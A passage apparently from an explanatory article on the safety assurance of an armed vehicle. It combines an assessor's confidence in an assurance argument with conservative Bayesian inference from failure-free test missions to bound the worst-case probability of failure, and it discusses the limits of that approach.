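For the armed vehicle, y is one in 10,000. If the assessor is 95% confident in the assurance case, x is 0.05 and the result is about 5%, or one mission in 20, nearly all of it from doubt about the argument. To claim that the vehicle fails on at most one mission in 1,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that it fails on at most one in 10,000. An assurance case for a complex system is unlikely to justify that much confidence by itself.

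A small number of tests improves the figure dramatically, because a vehicle that fails on every mission would fail its first test. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case after a run of failure-free trials. Applied to the vehicle, with 95% initial confidence, their method gives these results:

| Failure-free missions | Worst-case probability of failure on the next mission |
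|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 520 |
| 100 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 300 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8,400 |

Testing alone would give a much weaker result, since 300 failure-free missions support a 95% upper bound of only about one failure in 100 missions. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them suggests that an argument and a modest test programme provide much stronger evidence together than either does alone. The argument makes a low failure rate plausible, and the tests rule out most of the ways the argument could be badly wrong.

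The result depends on the assessor's 95% confidence in the argument, which is an opinion. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence from doubts "very much a research topic", and say that in many cases engineers can only judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. The missions must also resemble future use. If the argument is wrong only about enemy deception, 1,000 missions without an enemy would not expose the error, and most of the original 5% doubt could remain when a war starts.
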